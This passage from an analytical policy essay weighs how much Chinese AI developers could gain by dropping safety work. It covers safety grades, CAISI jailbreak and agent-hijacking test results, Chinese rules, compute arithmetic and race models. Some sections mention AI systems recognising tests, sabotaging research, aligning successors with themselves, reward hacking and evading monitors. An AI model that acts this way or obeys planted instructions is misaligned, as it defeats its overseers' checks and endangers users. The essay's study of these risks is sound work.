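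The reviewers praised Z.ai for building some safety research into its products and having arrangements for responding to incidents. They praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dividing safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Both companies scored better than Meta on current harms.

These grades are weak evidence about compute. Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern written frameworks, company governance or information sharing, which need few chips. The experts also relied largely on public material, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. The institute sent the companies a survey to fill the gaps, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, which directly lowered their marks because answering is one of the indicators. The Future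 of Life Institute (2026) also writes in a summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, which gives it an advocate's interest in strict grading. It did not grade Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or MiniMax.

### Work that companies do not publish

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, says that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority of their own. If so, most of their unpublished safety work is whatever regulators demand. But the account summarizes conversations, and a laboratory that does more than the rules require may not tell foreign visitors.

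Several people the visitors spoke to argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Many in the industry want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to say this. But if they are right, the chip shortage has already reduced safety testing, leaving less for a reckless government to cut.

A department's name can also overstate how much safety work it does. ByteDance set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team, and it reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality for ByteDance's models. A government that closed it to go faster would mostly be cutting capability work.

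### How Chinese models do on tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, and its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. When it published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The results are still worth considering because CAISI describes how it got them.

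NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When openly malicious requests used a common *jailbreak*, which is wording meant to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The evaluation also tested *hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models.

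A newer model from another company did better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the most promising of 31 public hijacking attacks for each task, and none took over the model. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required building working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards.

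CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that their developers add for the public. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the test left out any filters on Z.ai's service. The comparison is a fair measure of danger, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but it may understate how much safety work Z.ai does.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks either. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the strongest American models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts.

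Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, tests Chinese and American models and scores their risk on an index. It works among the companies and officials it writes about, which may make it gentler on them than CAISI, but its results are still unfavourable. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the first edition, reports consistently low risk for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, the index for hacking rose and then fell. According to posts on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026 but safety against loss of control was stagnating, and by August the risk indices had risen severalfold. Part of that rise may come from a new version of the test platform that Concordia launched in July.

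None of these results shows how many resources the safeguards require. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers may learn to refuse some of the same requests without any separate safety work. Customers also want models that resist hijacking, so a developer interested only in speed and sales would probably keep working on that resistance.

### What Chinese rules require

A company must register a chatbot with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. Compliance Week, a trade publication, describes this assessment as a check on content, not on what the model can do. Regulators also inspect companies and collect information on where their training data came from, how their algorithms work and which safety controls they use.

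The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also apply it to political content. According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, conformity with the Communist Party's idea of safety makes up a substantial part of the tests that the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, sets for AI models. A company can do a lot of work on political conformity without making its model any less dangerous in other ways. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models, and the most secure DeepSeek model still answered nearly every malicious request once CAISI used a jailbreak.

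China has mainly issued guidance on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework was at first close to a declaration of principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025). The second version, released in September 2025, was more detailed but still not binding, and Concordia reported on a third in September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern at China's most influential AI standards body about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

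Binding rules have changed less. China's first national standards on AI security address current harms, not the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law calls for better monitoring and evaluation of risks but places no new duties on developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. A major state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

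China also has new institutions for this work. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that another body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has invited companies to register for its assessments.

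### Which costs Beijing could waive

The government imposes the content tests, so it could waive those most easily, but they are also the tests it least wants to waive. They help the Party control what people read, and the Party would want that control even if China led the world in AI.

Waiving them would also free few chips. An assessment of 100,000 questions, for example, would equal about 15 minutes of normal use for a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day. Cleaning political material out of training data and screening every answer in daily use must take more computing power, though no company has published how much. Registration mainly takes time, and it comes after a model is finished, so waiving it would bring forward that model's release but not the training of the next one. Beijing could get most of that benefit by moving favoured companies to the front of the queue without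 changing the standards.

The state also has its own reasons to keep rules on the security of AI agents, because it worries about foreign spies and criminals. When OpenClaw, a popular agent, spread in China in 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned that the agent could be a source of misinformation, and the country's cybersecurity response team issued guidance for users, companies and cloud providers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* also reports that the leading standards body drafted a guide to using such agents safely, from installation to removal.

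For the most part, Chinese law does not require tests for dangerous capabilities or research on loss of control, so Beijing has no rule to waive. It could tell companies to stop the voluntary work, but the assessments suggest that they do little of it.

Beijing allowed developers to publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from this that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may later set different rules for different levels of risk. Such rules would slow the spread of Chinese models more than their development, so developers would gain little research speed if Beijing introduced them and later dropped them.

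Beijing has changed how it weighs control against growth before. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle that follows China's view of its own technological and economic position. If Beijing felt China was falling behind, it might therefore loosen its rules. On present evidence, these would be rules on content and registration, and complying with them takes hardly any of the compute that Chinese developers lack.

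### If developers already do little

Suppose the low grades and the reports from Shanghai are accurate, and a typical Chinese developer gives 1 per cent of its compute to safety. In Gan's 18-month scenario, dropping that work would save about three days if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and about five days if compute does not grow. At a share of 5 per cent, it would save about 16 days with growing compute and 25 without. The 1 per cent is a guess, but dropping any share up to 5 per cent would save less than a month.

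Chinese developers would then already have most of the speed they could gain by neglecting safety, and they are still six or seven months behind. CAISI (2026) estimated a slightly longer gap for one model, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. The same arithmetic implies that raising these developers' safety share from nothing to 5 per cent would set them back by less than a month over those 18 months. Low safety spending therefore explains very little of how China stays this close despite having so few chips.

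Other companies with poor safety records haven't taken the lead either. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral both got an F in the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three highest grades and build most of the strongest models. This pattern is evidence against the idea that a developer can take the lead quickly by neglecting safety. It doesn't show that safety work helps a developer move faster, because rich companies can pay for both safety and capability.

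### If safety work is growing

There is also evidence that Chinese developers are doing more safety work than they used to. In August 2026, Z.ai gave a small group of partners access to GLM-5.3 but delayed the downloadable version, citing safety. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety for such a delay. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In October, Concordia's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking and new limits on hacking in Moonshot's Kimi.

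The more safety work a developer does, the more it could cut. Monitoring could come to use more compute than any other safety work, because it takes compute whenever the model runs. If Z.ai's screening and monitoring took as much compute as OpenAI's monitoring, switching them off would free about a sixth of the compute used for the work they cover. Most of that would probably be compute for serving customers, which Z.ai could move to research or use to serve more people.

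A developer that takes on safety work has more to cut later, but cutting it only restores the developer's earlier pace. If Chinese developers raised their safety share to 5 per cent next year and the government abolished the work the year after, their research would run about as fast as if they had never started.

The growth is also evidence about what Chinese companies want. They were already short of chips in 2026, but Z.ai still chose to delay a release and pay for extra safeguards. That is evidence against a general turn to recklessness, though it has weaknesses. A staged release uses few chips, and it can be good business because customers have to buy access from the developer while nobody else can host the model. Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to look responsible, since the third version of its framework came out shortly before President Xi met President Trump.

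The evidence is also weaker because all these steps came before 19 November 2026, when the American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Chips were already scarce for Chinese companies, but the rule may make them much scarcer. The people who told Asia Society's visitors that shortages lead companies to test less would expect safety work to shrink under the rule.

A breakdown of research compute from even one Chinese developer, like the one Anthropic published for a week in July 2026, would help to settle how much safety work there is to cut. So would a count of safety staff. Until a company publishes either, its next releases are the best guide. Z.ai is short of compute and already late with GLM-5.5, and it will have to decide whether to hold back the downloadable version as it did with GLM-5.3.

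## When cutting safety could matter more: automated research and a leader that slows down

The estimates so far mostly describe AI research as companies did it in 2026, when people directed most of the work and safety used a few per cent of the chips. If AI systems come to do most of the research themselves, safety work could need far more resources relative to other research. The leading country could also choose to slow down for safety while its rival does not. In either case, the country that is behind might gain more from neglecting safety than these estimates suggest.

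### How the safety tax could rise and then fall

Anthropic has reported that its model Claude now leads about a quarter of the work on the company's next models. If AI speeds up capability research sooner than safety research, developers will reach each new level of capability with less safety knowledge. A developer that wants the same protection as before must wait or use far more of its chips for safety.

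Capability research will probably speed up sooner than safety research. A computer can often score its results, for example by the share of maths problems a model solves. Safety results are harder to check, since a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that AI systems may become able to sabotage research and align the next model with themselves. A developer that suspects this can't simply hand its safety research over to them. If developers later learn to trust AI systems with safety research, that research will speed up too and the tax will fall again. The tax would therefore be highest while AI does most of the capability research but people still have to do or check the safety research.

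In Gan's 18-month scenario, the same compute advances capability ten times as fast at the end as at the start, while safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. A developer at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second. It therefore learns only a fifth as much about safety in the second half, and would need 12 more months to match the first.

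More chips could not replace those months. Gan assumes that half of the normal learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A developer that raised its safety share from 5 per cent to 100 per cent would have no chips left for anything else, and would learn about 2.7 times as fast instead of the five times it needs.

Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. If better models sped up safety research as much as they speed up capability research, most of the 12 months would disappear. But if Gan's assumption is roughly right, the sceptic's second premise, that safety takes a small part of a developer's compute and time, would be false for a developer that tried to keep its protection constant.

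A laggard would save a year by skipping a 12-month wait only if it had planned to wait, and the outside assessments of Chinese developers suggest that few of them would. A laggard that never planned to wait would gain only if the leader waited.

Laws could also make the tax larger. The AI Futures Project proposes that, once AI can automate software engineering, American companies should have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 per cent for capability research. A developer that followed those rules and then moved its safety compute into capability research would have six times as much compute for capability research, enough to close 65 per cent of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. But the Project expects the published safety research to advance capability about as much as another 5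 per cent of compute would. On that estimate, the move would only triple the effective compute for capability research and close 40 per cent of the gap.

These gains are more than ten times the 3.4 per cent that Gan's present-day shares imply. A laggard could get them only if it had already adopted similar rules.

### When checking takes longer than research

If AI systems design and run experiments, people may not be able to check the results fast enough. Chips would then sit idle until reviewers caught up, and a laboratory that dropped review would speed up without freeing any compute. This would be like the washing machine factory having plenty of steel but leaving its presses idle because the inspectors had fallen behind.

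OpenAI's recent proposals would add to the reviewers' work. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse so rigorously. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed the release of models.

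Much of this work needs people. OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The run should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that people should review training data by hand, alongside AI agents that clean it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not slow pretraining or deployment.

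Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 AI-designed experiments a week, but its staff can check only 40, and it builds only on checked results. It can then use 40 experiments a week. If it drops review, it can use all 100, or 2.5 times as many. Some results will be wrong, but the laboratory still comes out ahead unless more than 60 of the 100 are worthless or the bad ones mislead later work.

A laggard short of chips is less likely than the leader to have more experiments than its staff can review. Suppose each country has enough staff to check 200 experiments a week. The laggard has the chips to run 100, and the leader, with 16 times as many chips, could run 1,600 of the same size. The laggard can check everything it runs, so it gains nothing by dropping review. If the leader reviews everything, it can run only 200, and its advantage falls from 16 times to two. In practice the leader would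 run fewer, larger experiments, but each of its reviewers would still have more work to check. A review bottleneck would therefore help the laggard mainly by slowing a leader that was unwilling to skip review.

No developer is known to have measured how much of its research waits for human review. The available evidence is a warning from OpenAI, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it. OpenAI gave this warning while arguing for international standards, and it also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

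### Research agents need chips too

AI agents that do research run on the same scarce chips as the experiments. The AI Futures Project counts running these agents as part of research compute, along with training and experiments. A laggard that replaced researchers with agents would have fewer chips left for the experiments those agents designed. China has plenty of human researchers now, but if research were automated, its shortage of chips would mean it could run far fewer AI researchers than the United States.

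AI could also take over much of the review. OpenAI already monitors its models automatically, and its proposals combine agents with human reviewers. If agents did most of the checking, dropping the checks would free up chips rather than staff, and the gain would again depend on the share of chips used for safety.

Developers may also be able to keep the tax down by using their most compute-intensive safeguards only for the few most dangerous tasks. Suppose a safeguard multiplies a task's compute use by 100. If a developer applies it to one task in 1,000, total compute use rises by about 10 per cent. If the developer applies it to one task in 100, total compute use almost doubles. Human review can also be selective. Staff who can check 40 experiments a week could cover 800 by checking one in 20.

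This works only if the developer can tell beforehand which tasks are dangerous. Some are easy to identify, such as writing the goals for the next model's training or changing the system that monitors it. But an AI system could also sabotage research in a routine piece of code. Automated AI research also contains many tasks that affect the next model, so the fraction of dangerous tasks may be largest when developers most need it to be small. If the developer can identify the dangerous tasks, the overhead stays near 10 per cent, and a laggard that dropped the safeguards would free about an eleventh of its compute.

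### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

American developers have already accepted some delay for safety. OpenAI's halt in September lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

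How much a laggard gains from such caution depends on where its progress comes from. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here, a is the speed of the follower's own research, in units of capability per month. G is the capability gap between the two countries, and δ (delta) is the fraction of that gap that diffusion closes each month. In the simplest version, a and δ stay constant.

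If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. Own research takes the same amount off it every month, while diffusion takes off the same fraction of whatever is left, so diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer. After t months the gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stopped. Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

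The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time T* by this lag gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the ratio is 2, which makes u about 3.9 and δ about 0.13 per month. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80 per cent, of the follower's progress at first. In Gan's fuller version, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research, the figure is 81 per cent.

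With these numbers, the follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months after the halt and takes another six months to close the rest.

The six months and the 12 months are both judgments from the AI Futures Project, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce those numbers, and the 81 per cent follows from them.

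### Adding the laggard's own safety cut

Gan does not consider what happens if the follower also drops its safety work, but the effect can easily be calculated from the model. Moving a 5 per cent safety share into capability research speeds up the follower's own research by 4.9 per cent, as in the earlier estimates. In the fuller version of the model, that research supplies only 19 per cent of the follower's initial progress, so its total progress speeds up by about 0.9 per cent.

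In the constant-speed version, u falls from 3.92 to 3.74, which gives the saving of about 0.3 months mentioned earlier. The table repeats the calculation for the range of leads that the AI Futures Project considers plausible, with the same 12-month catch-up time.

| Lead when the leader halts | u | Progress from diffusion | Rise in follower's total speed after the cut | Catch-up time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
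| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 0.3% | 6 days |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 1.0% | 9 days |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 2.0% | 12 days |

Losing access to the leader's work would slow the follower far more than cutting safety would speed it up. Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, an increase about ten times as large as the reduction from cutting safety. If the leader responded to a reckless rival by guarding its models and methods better, the rival could easily end up slower than before.

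The same model also covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader keeps a steady speed ν (nu), the capability gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, the size at which the follower closes it as fast as the leader widens it. In the six-month case, the leader moves 4.9 times as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader slowed by only 1 per cent, the gap would therefore narrow by about 1.3 per cent, as much as it would if the follower dropped all its safety work.

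The follower's safety cut and a slowdown by the leader are closer in effect when the lag is measured in months, because a slower leader also takes longer to cover the remaining gap. The safety cut shortens the lag by about two days, and the leader would have to slow by nearly 5 per cent to do the same. But the leader can slow by much more than that, or stop, while the follower has no more safety work to cut once it has dropped it.

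### Who pays for the leader's caution

Extra safety work slows the leader only if it takes compute from capability research. Gan points out in a companion paper that a developer can also take compute from serving customers. Suppose the leader raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute. If all of the increase comes from capability research, that share falls from 50 to 30 per cent and the leader's pace drops by 23 per cent. In the constant-speed version, the capability gap then narrows by 28 per cent and the lag falls from 6.0 months to about 5.6. If the increase comes from serving customers instead, neither the gap nor the lag changes.

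Gan's simulations show the same contrast. For each policy, he calculates how long a follower that races throughout would need to catch up if the leader halted at the most vulnerable point on its path.

| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 9.9 months |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety, the rest for customers | 4.5 months |
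| Research only with older models | 3.9 months |
| Slowing whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 1.5 months |

The risk ceiling leaves the leader so exposed because it slows the leader late, when capability is high and the follower can almost catch up. Even so, the leader stays ahead under all five policies. In this calibration, it keeps its lead as long as it devotes at least about 0.86 per cent of its compute to capability research. If the follower cut its safety share from 5 per cent to zero, that minimum would rise to only about 0.95 per cent.

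The pauses of 2026 were also too limited to have a large effect on a country's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic halted only some of their work, at different times, while other American companies continued. In the constant-speed model, a six-week halt by every American developer would have narrowed the capability gap by about a fifth. Within about five months of restarting, the gap would have widened by half that amount, because a closer follower has less to copy. The AI Futures Project notes that a slower United States gives Chinese companies weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

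### Longer pauses and what follows them

A long pause can help a laggard even if the visible gap between its models and the leader's stays the same. If both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, a laggard that later breaks the agreement in secret will catch up faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's calibration, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and to 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

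Catching up would not necessarily let the laggard win. In one of Gan's cases, the laggard overtakes the leader while the leader waits for 36 months. The leader still reaches the end of the capability scale first, in month 39.6, because the laggard has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. A temporary lead would matter if the laggard could use it to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres, before the leader regained the lead.

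### What would reverse the result

The 13 per cent figure may understate what China can do by itself. With an exponent of 0.5, a follower would reach that speed with only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, a compute gap of almost 60. At the estimated gap of 16, an equally efficient follower's own research would run at a quarter of the leader's speed. Gan calculates a similar case, with a ratio of 0.27, in which the follower gets 61 per cent of its progress from diffusion and catches a halted leader in 9.1 months. In that case, dropping a 5 per cent safety share would raise the follower's initial speed by 1.9 per cent, about twice as much as before but still very little.

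The laggard's choices would matter more if it had as much compute as the leader. Gan estimates that such a laggard, starting six months behind, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, assuming no diffusion. It would take less than six months because it would have more compute than the leader had when covering the same ground. Cutting safety work that used 5 per cent of its resources would save it about six more days.

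However, if the leader kept moving at a constant speed, the gains of an equally fast follower that did not benefit from diffusion would accumulate. If this follower sped up by 4.9 per cent, it would gain about a month on the leader every 20 months and eventually overtake it. The argument that small gains add up with each generation of models holds in this case, but for a follower that relies on copying, the gain levels off at a couple of days.

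Cutting safety work would help the laggard more if the safety share were larger or the exponent were higher. With a 20 per cent share, dropping safety work would shorten the 12-month catch-up time by about a month, or by about two months if progress were also proportional to compute.

The result would change most if human review were holding the laggard back. If dropping review made its own research 2.5 times as fast, as in the example of the 100 experiments, it would catch a halted leader in about seven months instead of 12. Even if the leader continued its research, the capability gap would narrow by 38 per cent. But this applies only if the laggard's chips sit idle while people review the work, and by late 2026 Chinese developers instead had people waiting for chips.

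## Whether a laggard would take the gamble

Dropping safety work would probably gain a state in China's position a few weeks at most. The sceptic's fifth premise, that the added danger is not small, doesn't show that a government would be wrong to take the gamble, because even a large danger can be worth running if the alternative is bad enough. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how much those weeks improve the state's chances of coming first and how bad coming second would be.

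### When the gamble pays

Suppose that the laggard wins the race, loses it, or suffers a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone. Winning is worth W, losing is worth L, and a catastrophe costs D. If the laggard keeps its safety work, a catastrophe happens with probability r, and otherwise the laggard wins with probability p. Its prospects are then worth

(1 − r)[pW + (1 − p)L] − rD

Dropping safety work raises its chance of winning by Δ and the risk of catastrophe by ρ:

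(1 − r − ρ)[(p + Δ)W + (1 − p − Δ)L] − (r + ρ)D

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the cut pays when

(1 − r − ρ)Δ(W − L) > ρ[pW + (1 − p)L + D]

The left side is the extra chance of winning instead of losing, which counts only if there is no catastrophe. The right side is the added risk of catastrophe multiplied by what the state would lose in one.

Suppose a state could raise its chance of winning from 5 to 6 per cent. Let r be 0, W be 1 and D be 0, so that a catastrophe is worth nothing. If losing is also worth nothing, the gamble is worth taking when 0.01(1 − ρ) > 0.05ρ, which means the added risk ρ must be below about 17 per cent. If losing is worth half as much as winning, the condition becomes 0.005(1 − ρ) > 0.525ρ, and the added risk must be below about 0.9 per cent.

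The difference comes from what the state has to lose. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, the state has only its chance of winning to lose, and cutting safety work raises that from 5 to 6 per cent. If losing still leaves it with half the value of winning, a catastrophe would destroy value it was almost sure to have. The gamble is therefore irrational when losing is clearly better than catastrophe and the added risk is more than slight, not simply because the gain is small.

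The next table gives other values of L for the same one-point gain.

| Value of losing (catastrophe = 0, winning = 1) | Highest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% |

The table also applies to states that value a catastrophe far below zero, because the limit depends only on where losing falls between a catastrophe and winning. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1, losing is again halfway between the other two, and the limit is 0.9 per cent.

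Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk. If cutting safety work raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, an added risk of 10 per cent would make sense only if losing were worth less than 4 per cent of winning. That could be true if the winner could use its lead to dominate everyone else, which Rendall and colleagues treat as a key open issue. It could also be true for officials who are "gambling for resurrection" because they expect to fall from power if their country loses, even if the country would do quite well in second place.

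A state doesn't have less reason for caution if the leader's AI is likely to cause a catastrophe anyway, because the catastrophe would also destroy the gains from cutting safety work. If ρ is 17 per cent when r is zero, it is 8.5 per cent when r is 50 per cent, because the race has a meaningful winner only half the time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states race to deploy rather than wait, however large the catastrophe would be, because the loss is the same in every player's payoff and cancels out. D also drops out of the inequality above if ρ is zero, meaning the state expects the same risk whatever it does. A state might believe that if it were sure its rival would deploy an equally dangerous system. But a laggard that drops its safety work while the leader keeps testing adds a risk that would not otherwise exist, so the size of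 the catastrophe does affect its choice.

### How much a few weeks improve the odds

The one-point gain was only an assumption. Replacing it requires knowing how much a head start improves the chance of winning. In Gan's model of companies competing for a commercial prize, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5.

Cutting the 5 per cent share that went to safety work saved about half a month on an 18-month path. Under Gan's formula, saving half a month raises a 5 per cent chance of winning to only 5.2 per cent. Raising it by one percentage point, to 6 per cent, would require saving about two and a half months.

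Gan chose this sensitivity, rather than measuring it, so that the companies in his model would put half of their compute into capability research. It describes a market in which customers can switch to a later product, and a contestant six months behind would still win 39 per cent of the time. If a six-month lag leaves a state with only a 5 per cent chance, then timing must matter much more, and each month gained must multiply the odds of winning by about 1.63. Gaining half a month would then raise the state's chance by 1.3 percentage points.

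But a follower that relies on copying would gain about two days on a leader that keeps moving, not half a month, as the earlier calculation showed. Even in the sharper contest, two days add only about 0.16 points.

| Head start and contest | Gain in chance of winning | Highest added risk if L = 0 | Highest added risk if L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month, Gan's sensitivity | 0.2 points | 3.5% | 0.17% |
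| Half a month, sharper contest | 1.3 points | 21% | 1.2% |
| Two days, sharper contest | 0.16 points | 3.0% | 0.15% |

A one-point gain is therefore possible, but it is a generous estimate. Such a gain requires a race in which a few weeks matter a great deal and a laggard that makes most of its progress by itself.

### How much danger the cut adds

Nobody has measured ρ either, but Gan's 18-month scenario implies a figure. In that scenario, the monthly danger is multiplied by e^(−S), where S is the developer's accumulated safety knowledge, so the danger falls as S grows. With a 5 per cent safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month.

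A developer that dropped its safety research would learn half as fast. After 18 months, S would be 0.78 instead of 1.55, and the danger at that point would be 2.2 times as high. Because most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes near the end, when the missing knowledge matters most, the total danger over the whole path would roughly double. The probability of catastrophe would rise from 25 per cent to about 43 per cent in the lower of Gan's two cases, and from 75 per cent to about 94 per cent in the higher.

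The cut therefore adds about 18 percentage points of risk in both cases. That is more than any limit in the tables above except the 21 per cent for the sharper contest. Those limits assume no other risk, and a background risk of 25 per cent lowers the 21 per cent to about 16. On these numbers, the gamble is not worth taking even for a state that thinks losing is as bad as catastrophe.

This supports the fifth premise, but Gan's probabilities, like his other inputs, are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the developer learns about safety only from its own work. A laggard would add less danger if it adopted the leader's published safety methods, or if its systems never became capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though in the second case it would be very unlikely to win the race.

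In Gan's model, developers learn the most from their first bit of safety research, so one that already does little may add more danger by stopping than it expects. A developer with a 1 per cent safety share learns 72 per cent as fast as one with a 5 per cent share, and a developer that does no safety research learns 50 per cent as fast. Dropping the last 1 per cent therefore loses nearly half as much learning as dropping the full 5 per cent, and it saves only about three days.

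The inequality also assumes that the laggard's AI can cause a catastrophe even if the laggard loses. Some models assume that only the winner's AI can. Under that assumption, the danger matters only in the 6 per cent of cases in which the laggard wins, so the state can accept a more dangerous system. For a one-point gain, the gamble is worthwhile if the system's added risk of catastrophe after a win is below 17 per cent when L is 0, or below 8 per cent when L is 0.5. Gan's lower case implies a risk of about 25 per cent (18 points out of the 75 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe), so the gamble is still not worthwhile. Which assumption is better depends on the danger. An AI that takes control from people would probably have to be among the most capable, but a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen would not.

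### The speed gain in race models

Most formal models of AI races assume that careless developers move faster, and their results depend heavily on how much faster.

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In it, competing teams choose how much safety to give up, and giving up more makes a team more likely to finish first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues build on this model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and write that teams skimp more on safety when they know too much about each other's progress.

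In the newer model, a leader and a laggard each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system causes a catastrophe. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by 4.5 or 2.1, depending on how uncertain the requirements for superintelligence are. A laggard with a 5 per cent chance of winning would therefore raise it to 19 or 10 per cent by racing alone.

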